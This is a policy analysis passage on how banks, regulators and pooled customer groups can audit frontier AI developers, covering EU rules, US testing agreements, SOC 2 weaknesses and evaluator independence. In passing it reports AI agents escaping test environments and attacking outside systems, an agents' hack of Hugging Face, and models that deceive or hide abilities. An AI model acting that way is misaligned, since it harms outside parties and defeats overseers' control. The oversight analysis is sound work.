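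In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI*, a statement of 31 July 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities also said that they were adding AI-related risks to their methods for examining existing critical suppliers and expected to cover these risks in the 2027 examinations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell frontier models through their clouds, so the examinations could include the models. But their stated purpose is to find out how well the suppliers would withstand attackers who use AI. A supplier could withstand such attacks well and still sell a model that misreads loan applications.

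### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US government tests frontier models before release, mostly by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects that the centre calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, concentrates on national security and depends on the developers' consent. She also argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

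In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Neither the order nor the agreements create a right of access, because a developer can decline without breaking the law.

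Declining may still be unwise. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A government that can do this will probably get most of the access it asks for. But a developer cannot tell in advance what it must provide or on what grounds it may object, and officials have no duty to continue testing if they lose interest. The EU's rules are slower, but they specify the grounds, the form of access and the penalty.

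| | EU AI Act | DORA oversight | US agreements and June order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers specialist AI developers** | Yes | Not yet | Those that agree |
| **Main concern** | Compliance and systemic risk | Resilience of the financial system | National security |
| **What officials can examine** | Documents and models, including weights and source code | Records, premises and systems of designated suppliers | What the developer agrees to show |
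| **If the company refuses** | Fine of up to 3 percent of yearly turnover | Daily penalty for up to six months | No penalty for refusing, though officials have other forms of pressure |
| **What customers learn** | No duty to publish evaluations | Possibly, that a supplier has rejected a recommendation | Only what officials or developers choose to publish |

### What customers can demand

None of these powers belongs to a customer, and the regulators' statement of July 2026 did not give customers any. It encourages financial firms to keep a full inventory of their technology, fix known weaknesses faster and rehearse for attacks that hit several systems at once. It also suggests that they enforce security standards throughout their supply chains. Its annex describes these as examples and creates no new requirements. The European Central Bank was more insistent with the largest banks. Out-Law's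 *Frontier AI* reports that it gave them until the end of October to submit action plans and told them to verify that their supplier management was fit for purpose.

In the annex, the authorities warn that yearly penetration tests and compliance audits may be too infrequent when attackers using AI can exploit a new weakness almost immediately. They were referring to banks' own defences, but the same reasoning applies to a developer's yearly shared report. A bank that reads a report in March about controls tested the previous autumn learns little about a weakness that appeared in February.

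Lawyers still expect the statement to strengthen the banks' position in negotiations. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA*, written for suppliers, says the statement imposes no new legal duties on them but reinforces the contract terms DORA already requires, including audit and inspection rights. It tells AI suppliers to expect questions about how they govern model development, how their models fail and which subcontractors they use. Suppliers whose service supports a critical or important function may also have to take part in threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. Goodwin thinks the scrutiny will come to resemble what cloud providers already face. It also advises suppliers to hold their customers to the principle of proportionality, so the negotiations are unlikely to be easy.

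Banks and developers negotiate their contracts in private, so outsiders usually cannot see what audit terms a bank obtained. EU law sets a minimum that applies well beyond banking. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must agree to contribute to audits, including inspections, by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. Loan files contain a lot of personal data, so an EU credit union that sends them to a developer under such an arrangement has a legal basis for asking who can open them, even if DORA does not help it. This right covers how the developer handles the data but does not extend to how accurately the model reads it.

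Both laws work best when the customer deals directly with the developer. Often the bank buys loan software from another company, which sends the documents on to a frontier model. Business Quarter notes that financial firms must also consider such hidden dependencies. The bank can audit the software company, but it has no contract with the developer. Unless the software company has secured audit rights that its customers can use, the bank's right does not extend to the model.

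In 2026, British banking leaders were frustrated that they could not test Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI moves into UK banks as Anthropic restricts access to Mythos*, which relies on a BBC report. Anthropic had restricted the model to a small group of vetted organisations because it feared misuse. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer its own cybersecurity model to Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide. Santander and NatWest already had it.

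The episode is weaker evidence for a customer's right to examine models than it may seem, because the banks wanted to use a product that Anthropic would not yet sell them. A contractual audit right would not have helped them, since they had no contract for it. And if every bank could demand access to a model that is good at breaking into computers, each bank given access would add to the danger that made Anthropic cautious.

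But the banks did have a legitimate interest. Criminals might get hold of Mythos, or an equally capable model, and threaten even banks that never use it. A bank cannot judge that threat by reading about its own suppliers. A regulator could test the model and tell every bank what to prepare for, without giving any of them access. For models too dangerous to sell widely, this is better than giving each customer a right to examine them, but it works only if the regulator has access and shares what it learns.

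Customers can also prompt a regulator to act. Under the AI Act, a company that builds its own system on a general-purpose model can lodge a complaint against the developer. If the Commission opens proceedings as a result and then wants to close them without a decision against the developer, the complainant may first give its views. A bank that built its own loan-reading system might qualify. It could not make the Commission investigate, but it could report a suspicion that it had no means of checking itself.

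### Cost, secrecy and expertise

The objection about cost applies mainly to customers. If each examination costs $1 million, five regulators could each examine five developers for $25 million, whereas a thousand customers would spend $5 billion doing the same. Because the regulators would repeat one another's tests, they might catch one another's mistakes. Under DORA, overseers recover their costs through fees from the suppliers they supervise, so the work need not wait for public funding. Customers should examine a developer themselves only when they have a specific reason, such as an incident or a gap in the report that matters to them.

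Secrecy is a harder problem because each regulator with access to a model's weights is another target for thieves, and a legal duty of confidentiality does not stop hackers. The Commission must check an appointed expert's security arrangements before the appointment, and the expert must maintain them throughout. Switching off a developer's logs hides the regulator's questions from the developer, but it could also hide the use of a stolen regulator's password. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logs only to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation, and it would be wise to keep its own logs whenever it does.

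The risk also depends on what access the regulator asks for. A regulator can repeat most tests of a model's behaviour through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

Critics of direct access have a stronger argument when they doubt that regulators have the expertise. Stan counts 36 people in the EU unit that enforces the new powers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Hatheway notes that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. An inspector who does not understand the answers may also reassure people without good reason.

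However, 36 people can do more than it might seem, because there are few frontier developers. If 12 of the 36 only examined models, and each examination took five people three months, they could complete nine a year. That would be enough to examine models from every leading developer regularly, but not every new model.

Appointed experts could fill some of the gaps, but the best-known ones may be hard to appoint. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with OpenAI, which the Commission would have to weigh. It does not have to reject every expert with such an agreement, and doing so would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models. But if it appoints them freely, it may get its second opinion from the same organisation that gave the first. Academics and security researchers without such contracts would be a useful alternative, and the Commission could train some of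 them before an emergency by pairing them with its own staff.

A bank's auditors can read a list of the developer's engineers who have access to the bank's loan files, ask why a former employee is still on it, and check whether the developer told customers before it changed the model. They would struggle to judge whether the model might deceive its users, and a right of access would not make them better at that.

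## The case for shared reports with access rights held in reserve

A bank can leave most of the examination to specialists and keep the right to do some itself. Under the third position, the bank with the loan applications reads the developer's shared report every year and tests the model on them through the ordinary interface. It sends examiners to the developer only when it has reason to doubt the report or the model. European banks already deal with cloud providers in roughly this way. Computer Weekly reported that the large providers accepted pooled audits and certifications, so the compromise has worked with suppliers that had plenty of bargaining power.

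The obvious doubt is whether a reserved right does anything in the years when nobody uses it.

### What a seldom-used right can do

The right to examine the model directly gives customers some influence over what the shared report covers. Suppose several banks want next year's report to test how the model reads applications in Polish, which would cost the developer $200,000. Suppose also that if the developer refuses, each of its thousand customers has a 0.5 percent chance of conducting its own examination, at a cost to the developer of $100,000 in staff time. The developer should then expect five examinations costing $500,000 in total. Adding the Polish tests would be cheaper, even though each customer is unlikely to use its right.

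Pooling weakens this pressure, because one joint examination might cost the developer $150,000, less than the Polish tests. A pool has to influence the developer in other ways, such as through the prospect that forty banks will read an unfavourable finding.

The right also helps after an incident, because the bank does not have to negotiate access when the developer's lawyers are least inclined to grant it. The contract can settle in advance the confidentiality terms, the security checks on examiners and whom to contact. The right may deter misconduct too, but Olken's study of road audits suggests that a small chance of inspection does not deter much.

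### The objection that unused rights decay

Suppose six of the bank's auditors examine the developer in 2027, and a fifth of such staff leave each year. By 2032 about two of the six will remain, and the model they learned on will be long out of use. A finance director who sees the examination budget unspent four years in a row will probably cut it. If the developer notices, it can stop worrying about the 0.5 percent. The access right might even harm the bank, since after a failure a supervisor could ask why the bank had never used it.

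Contracts can also stop including a right of access once shared reports become normal. When the EBA published its cloud proposals in May 2017, the law firm RPC wrote in *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits* (2017) that banks no longer needed an independent right to audit their providers. The final recommendations kept the right, but a bank that had followed RPC's note might have given it up in negotiations.

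The best remedy is for the bank to use its audit right on a schedule. A provider might treat the agreed audit frequency as a ceiling, but it also helps the bank, because a scheduled audit gets a budget. The Commission's 2024 regulation (available on EUR-Lex) requires periodic tests of the bank's plan for leaving a supplier, and the bank could rehearse its audit right too. Once a year it might ask the developer who opened ten named loan files in the past month, and send someone to check the answer against the developer's records. This would take a few days and show whether the contacts and paperwork still worked.

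The bank's auditors won't learn from a drill how to recognise a model that hides its abilities. The loss of unused skills is therefore a strong objection to relying on a thousand medium-sized customers, each with its own access rights. It is a much weaker objection to relying on a pool of customers or a regulator that examines at least one developer every year and keeps specialists to do it.

### The banking conditions rewritten for models

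The EU's conditions for relying on a provider's report apply when a bank buys the model as a technology service. If the bank instead hires a company to process loans, and that company uses a model, it is less clear whether they apply. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* explains that under the EBA's draft guidelines, the bank would decide whether the technology is material enough for DORA to apply.

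The table sets each condition beside a counterpart for a report on a frontier model.

| Condition for a cloud report | Counterpart for a model evaluation | Does it translate? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank is satisfied with the audit plan | The bank learns in advance which model version, safeguards and risks the evaluator will test, and how thoroughly | Needs changing, because the exact questions must stay secret |
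| The report covers the bank's key systems and controls | The report names the version, instructions, filters and tools that the bank uses, and covers the failures it fears | Directly for the version; needs changing for the risks |
| The bank ensures compliance with regulatory requirements | The bank compares the results with its own legal duties on lending and data | Directly |
| The bank studies the report and checks that it is not obsolete | The report expires when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, whatever the date on the cover | Needs changing |
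| Future reports cover the key systems | The next report covers whichever model the bank will be using by then | Needs changing |
| The examiner is competent | The examiner can test models and also audit a company | Needs changing |
| The examiner followed widely recognised standards | The evaluator followed an accepted standard for testing a model's behaviour | Fails |
| The examiner tested whether key controls worked | The evaluator tried to get past the filters while they were running | Directly |
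| The bank can request a wider scope | The bank can ask for another risk, language or setting | Directly |
| The bank can audit alone or with others | The bank can examine the company and test the model more deeply than an ordinary user | Directly for the company; needs express wording for the model |
| The bank does not rely solely on reports over time | The bank runs its own tests on every version it adopts | Needs changing, because the bank must count versions as well as years |

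Because there is no widely recognised standard for testing model behaviour, a bank that reads the regulation strictly cannot rely on a developer's report to establish how the model behaves. It can rely on the report for the developer's procedures, for which the accountants have criteria, and treat the rest as supporting evidence for its own or pooled tests.

The White House's voluntary cybersecurity tests, announced in August 2026, would do even worse, because a bank that cannot learn what the tests covered cannot meet even the first condition. In *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), PYMNTS expected banks to treat the tests as something close to a seal of inspection, although the administration had not released its metrics or said which results it would disclose.

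Choosing risks is also hard, because the bank cannot list every way a model might misread an application, whereas a cloud customer can list the databases it depends on. The bank's scope clause should name known failures, such as confusing gross with net income, and reserve part of the evaluator's time for open-ended testing. The audit plan could specify 2,000 tests on loan documents and another 20 days of unscripted work without revealing the questions.

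Nobody has settled what makes an evaluator competent either. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators need, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The bank should also ask whether the evaluator hopes the developer will invite it back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a set of rules for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum because they cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. A customer's own right of access avoids that problem because an examiner using that right doesn't need the developer's invitation.

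Pinsent Masons describes the original conditions as primarily internal obligations for the bank and finds only two explicit requirements for the contract, one of which is the right to request a wider scope. With a model, the bank would need more from the developer, because it cannot tell whether a report is obsolete unless it knows whether the developer has changed a filter, for example. The bank should therefore ask for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its standing instructions or its safeguards, and for the old version to stay available long enough to compare the two. This may be the most useful addition to the contract, because without it the bank could be relying on a report about a model it no longer uses.

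### An evaluation commissioned by customers

Banks that use the same model could commission an evaluation together, as members of the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group do for cloud services. European law already allows this, because the Commission's regulation permits pooled testing as well as pooled audits.

Forty banks that pooled their tests could learn more than one bank testing alone. If the model badly misreads one application in a thousand, a bank that tests 500 applications has only about a 39 percent chance of seeing the fault. If each of the forty banks contributed 500 applications, the group would expect to see the fault about 20 times in 20,000, enough to notice what the misread applications have in common.

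The group could admit any direct customer of the developer whose contract allows pooled testing. It should also admit companies that sell loan software built on the model, because the banks that use this software often have no contract with the developer. Few banks employ people who can evaluate a frontier model, so an AI group, unlike the cloud group, would need to hire specialists. The banks' own auditors could still check the developer's records.

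The developer will want a say in the scope. *Pooled audits*, a talk by DiMaria, Bako and Pfeiffer about the cloud group, describes the banks and the provider agreeing on scope and method together. For an AI model, the developer should have a say in how the evaluators protect its secrets and when they run heavy tests, but not in which failures they look for.

Such a group could afford a $1 million evaluation by charging its ten largest banks $70,000 each and the other thirty $10,000 each. The money would also help the evaluators, many of which are small and at risk of depending financially on the AI companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious remedy, a central body that would accredit evaluators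 and fund their work. A customers' group would need only the developer's permission, and members that already have pooled audit rights could rely on their contracts.

The evaluators could run most tests through the ordinary interface and do anything more sensitive on the developer's premises. The banks also have confidential information to protect. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks fear that proprietary knowledge they share with developers could help train future competitors. A set of 20,000 loan applications with their outcomes is that sort of knowledge, so the group should remove names, alter identifying details, and get the developer's written agreement not to keep the files or train on them. A developer that wants such data for other purposes may be more willing to agree to the banks' terms.

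Members could share findings about the model but should keep their lending rules and prices to themselves, since they compete with one another. Each should decide alone whether to continue buying, because a joint decision to stop could look like an illegal boycott. The group would need advice from competition lawyers before discussing one. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that agreements between developers and assessors should never keep findings from regulators, and a banks' group should insist that its own confidentiality agreement with the developer makes the same exception for its members' supervisors.

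At least one effort in 2026 resembles such a group. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) mentions that banks are working together to stress-test frontier models for security vulnerabilities. The article does not name the banks or say whether any developer has given them special access, so it is unclear whether they are examining the developers or only using the models as customers. It also describes a separate coalition of more than 40 companies in banking, energy, telecommunications and other industries, which the head of JPMorgan Chase has been assembling since July. The coalition aims to develop a shared understanding of AI's risks and the safeguards needed. A group that large could commission evaluations, but its reported aims do not include examining developers.

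### Events that could bring the right into play

Customers with no access right might accept one that applies only after certain events. For a European bank that uses a model to support a critical function, this limit would probably be unlawful, because DORA requires an unrestricted right. The bank can still keep an internal list of events that require its managers to examine the developer or record why they did not. This also helps prevent decay. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Commission's regulation leaves room for ad hoc audits when new risks appear or a supplier's operations change materially, and the contract should expressly allow them.

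**A serious incident.** In August 2026, *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its AI agents had broken out of their isolated test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems. An access clause limited to incidents "affecting the customer's service" would not have covered this unless the customer was one of the victims. A clause covering any serious incident at the developer would have entitled every customer to access on the same day, when the developer most needed its staff to fix the problem. A workable clause would start with one joint examination, by the pool or a regulator, and then let a bank follow up alone if the findings concerned its own service. Evaluators who already work inside the developer could start sooner, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants them to investigate significant incidents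 of real-world harm. The clause also needs a duty to notify customers, so that the bank learns of the incident.

If a contract grants direct access after a major change to the model, the parties could disagree about what counts as "major", and a developer could avoid the clause by calling a new model an update. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes safety frameworks in which crossing a capability threshold triggers further risk evaluation. Those thresholds concern dangerous abilities, so a model could get worse at reading loan applications without crossing any of them. The bank can better detect such a decline by running the same 500 applications through both versions.

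Suppose the old version misread 10 applications and the new one misreads 20. From the totals alone, the bank would estimate that chance produces a rise this large about 5 percent of the time. If the new version misreads the same 10 applications and 10 more, chance is a much weaker explanation. If the two versions were equally good, all 10 changes would be for the worse only about once in a thousand times. The bank and the developer could agree in advance that such a result entitles the bank to an explanation and, if the developer doesn't provide one, to an examination. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the bank should run each application several times before making a claim.

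**A qualified opinion** is recorded in a dated document, so nobody can easily dispute that it was issued. But the more a qualification harms the developer, the harder the developer will press the examiner to soften it or leave the awkward subject out. Model evaluations have no standard form of opinion, so the contract would have to list equivalents, such as a failed test, a refusal of access that the evaluator reports, or a conclusion that the evaluator later withdraws. The list should include a missing report, because otherwise a developer that expected a bad one could publish nothing.

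**A refusal to widen the scope** is the most workable of the four. The bank asks in writing for the next report to cover a specified subject, and if the developer refuses or does not answer within 30 days, the bank may examine that subject itself. The developer can avoid the examination by agreeing, which is what the bank wanted. A bank could abuse the clause by asking for something it knows the developer must refuse, such as a copy of the weights, so the request should concern only the systems and risks relevant to the bank's own use. The bank should also regain the right to examine the subject if the developer agrees but the report then covers it only briefly and vaguely.

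None of these events would trigger an examination for a fault that everybody has overlooked. The bank therefore also needs a few examinations that don't depend on a trigger, and the agreed schedule can provide them. A regulator can also provide them if it has a power like the one the FRONTIER Act would give officials to order an extra assessment at any time.

### Where the arrangement could still fail

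In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. It also warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A system that holds access rights in reserve would have to avoid all three failures, which is a demanding test.

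Access rights held in reserve work fairly well for finding risks that the shared report missed, because a customer can examine areas it did not cover. But customers look mainly for dangers to themselves, so regulators would still need to examine the risks that no customer has much reason to pay to investigate.

The arrangement gives less protection to people who are not customers. A loan applicant has no contract with the developer and no right to examine anything. The bank's own test may also hide harm to applicants. It compares the model's ratings with how old loans turned out, which is possible only for applications the bank approved, since nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model could wrongly reject the same good applicants the bank always had and still get an excellent score. The bank should include refused applications in its tests and have experienced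 lenders judge them afresh, without seeing the original decision.

Whether the arrangement protects people or companies depends largely on what follows an examination. Miranda Bogen, who heads CDT's AI Governance Lab, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A European bank has some of those tools, because the Commission's regulation requires it to decide how to respond to a supplier's shortcomings, monitor the repairs against a deadline and keep a tested plan for leaving the supplier. A bank that finds a serious fault but has no other model ready can do little more than complain.

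Bogen and colleagues also warn of "regulatory moats", rules that only large companies can afford to satisfy. A developer with thousands of employees can host a pooled evaluation and answer a dozen customers' requests in the same quarter. One with sixty employees might have to stop work on its next model to do the same. If it stopped selling to banks instead, the banks would have fewer developers to turn to when an examination went badly.

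## Can a report be trusted when the examined company hires the examiner?

A cloud provider that wants a SOC 2 report chooses the accounting firm, pays its fee and decides which systems it examines. The firm knows that an unhappy client can hire someone else next year. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser argues that auditors win repeat business by working quickly and keeping clients satisfied, which makes their audits less rigorous.

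Even a careful examiner can produce a misleading report if the company limits what the report covers to hide problems. Zeltser points out that companies have an incentive to leave out their weakest processes and to choose a period that avoids known trouble. Suppose the AI developer from the earlier examples skipped its third-quarter review of who can open customers' files. It could commission a Type 2 report on October to March, when both quarterly reviews took place, and get a clean opinion in which every sentence was true. The bank could catch this by checking when the previous report ended. If it ended on 30 June, neither report covers July to September.

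### Fast and cheap SOC 2 reports

In 2026, accountants who produce SOC 2 reports told the Journal of Accountancy that the reports were losing credibility. They said that dozens of software vendors now sell tools for collecting the evidence, and that some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign an opinion, so some refer clients to firms that can, often small ones. In their marketing, they sometimes suggest that they handle thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

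If a firm's ten examiners each work 220 days a year and the firm signs 1,000 reports in that time, each report gets about two days of work. That is enough to read the managers' description and ask them some questions, but hardly enough to test whether a hundred controls worked all year. The accountants also doubt an examiner's independence if the examiner has accepted an unrealistic deadline, or if the vendor that referred the client has promised a favourable outcome.

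These critics are not neutral, because they work for established firms under pressure to match their rivals' prices. The vendors reply that they have made the reports more accessible. Their tools can also help, since a complete access log is better evidence than a few screenshots the client picked. The problem arises when one vendor sells a company its controls, gathers the evidence and finds the examiner.

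In March 2026, the anonymous group DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the startup Delve produced fake evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that signed without checking. Corporate Compliance Insights describes the group as former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet, and reports their claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical. Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

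The allegation that these reports are worthless has not been proven. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because all SOC 2 reports use the same criteria and plenty of stock language, but hundreds of companies should not have nearly the same description of their own systems. Delve's defence is also troubling, because if the auditor relies on the vendor's templates and the customer relies on the auditor's signature, nobody may have looked at the system. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones that face the legal consequences.

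The accounting profession has taken some steps to improve the quality of SOC examinations, but it has done little about who hires the examiner. Zeltser notes that the AICPA has listed common deficiencies and requires peer reviewers to look at firms' SOC work, but he knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination. The AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center whose member firms could display a badge, which might help buyers avoid the worst firms.

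A frontier developer can afford a reputable examiner. The bank is more likely to get a worthless report from the small company that sells it loan software built on the developer's model.

### What good reports missed at Microsoft

Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 reports and many other certifications when Chinese government hackers broke into Exchange Online, its email service, in May 2023. The hackers got into the accounts of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department, one of its customers, discovered it in June, as Fortune (2024) reported.

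The Cyber Safety Review Board then spent about eight months investigating. *Cyber Safety Review Board releases report on Microsoft Online Exchange incident* (2024) describes the Board as a panel of senior government officials and private-sector security experts, and says it also reviewed how cloud providers in general check users' identities. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the Board's conclusion that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. CRN's *Microsoft’s ‘Inadequate’ Security Behind Cloud Email Breach* reports that one of the failures was Microsoft's inability to detect on its own that someone had compromised its most important cryptographic secrets.

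So a provider can hold all the usual certifications and still have serious failings, and the examiners' reports may still have been accurate. A SOC 2 examiner tests whether the company's controls work but gives no opinion on its security culture. Staff can follow every listed control while the company neglects a danger that none of them addresses. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report on Summer 2023 Microsoft Online Exchange Incident* explains that the Board looked at operational and strategic decisions. The Board also had the advantage of hindsight, whereas an examiner in 2022 would have had to spot the weakness before anyone had used it.

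The inquiry is also weaker evidence for a legal right of access than it looks, because the Board had no regulatory or enforcement powers, according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*. It presumably relied on Microsoft's cooperation, which the company could hardly refuse after hackers had read a cabinet secretary's email. The main differences from a hired examiner were that the Board chose its own questions, published its findings and did not need Microsoft to hire it again.

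There is also no public sign that customers' audits had found the weakness, although the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group had planned to examine Microsoft's Azure cloud as early as 2018. One customer noticed something wrong with its own email, but that did not involve auditing the provider. For the bank, keeping its own records of what the AI model receives and returns might be as useful as another audit.

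FedRAMP, whose controls the government selects, did not prevent the intrusion either. The provider still usually hires the assessor, and a field experiment in India is better evidence of how much that matters.

### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped hiring their auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, takes the pollution readings that the rules specify, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, an audit firm may not examine the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false readings can lose its certificate.

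Nobody trusted the reports anyway. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 factories hired their auditors as before. For the other 233, chosen at random, four things changed:

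1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within two weeks. The colleges could not audit these factories themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
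4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, those auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a factory appears to comply without looking suspiciously clean.

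| | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, though some auditors still skewed their readings. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more truthfully at factories assigned to them than at factories that hired them. The regulator could therefore get much better reports from the existing auditors.

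Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of factories under the old system, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest factories. These had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them and could have their electricity cut off. Roughly three in ten factories in each group filed no report, so the reform did less about those that avoided examination altogether.

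Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating them does little if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients.

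Gujarat's old system resembled FedRAMP more than SOC 2, because the government had decided what the auditors would measure. The results show that certified examiners working from an official list can still mislead when the examined company hires them. American agencies do review a FedRAMP assessment before they authorise a service, whereas Gujarat's regulator had largely stopped reading its auditors' reports. The experiment did not test what happens when the company also chooses what the examiner measures, as with SOC 2.

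The comparison with frontier AI has other limits. Gujarat had hundreds of factories, dozens of audit firms and a measurement that two competent people could each take, whereas there are only a few frontier developers and not many more evaluators able to examine them. Evaluators also have less opportunity than Gujarat's auditors to sell a report without doing the work, because other researchers can repeat many of their tests on public models. A developer is more likely to undermine a report by preventing evaluators from investigating the most important question.

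### How AI evaluators depend on developers

An evaluator usually needs the developer's consent to examine unreleased models, see internal tests or talk to staff. In November 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published unusually full details of such an arrangement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises, starting in early December, to review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

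Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It receives the report before publication and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

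The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while negotiating the terms of its second. An accounting firm in that position worries about its next fee. Transluce has no fee to lose, but it could not do the work without access, and a central fund like Gujarat's would not remove that dependence.

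Transluce obtained some protection. It keeps editorial control, can take disputes to the board committee, and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Under a separate agreement with Apollo Research, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain limits on access publicly an essential part of that agreement. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

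These are respectable terms for a voluntary arrangement. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused three requests has reason to trust the conclusions less, but doesn't know what the evaluator would have found.

The four assessors that OpenAI chose also differ in how independent they are of the company. One of them, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which would be especially useful where the examined company might buy its examiner.

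Developers also influence when reports are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, in which it asked for time to fix problems before publication. This is ordinary good practice for a security flaw, since an early report would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker if assessors find that a model on sale misleads its users, because those users could protect themselves if they knew.

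An examiner that depends on a developer can still do critical work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the hack on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. The three investigators had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

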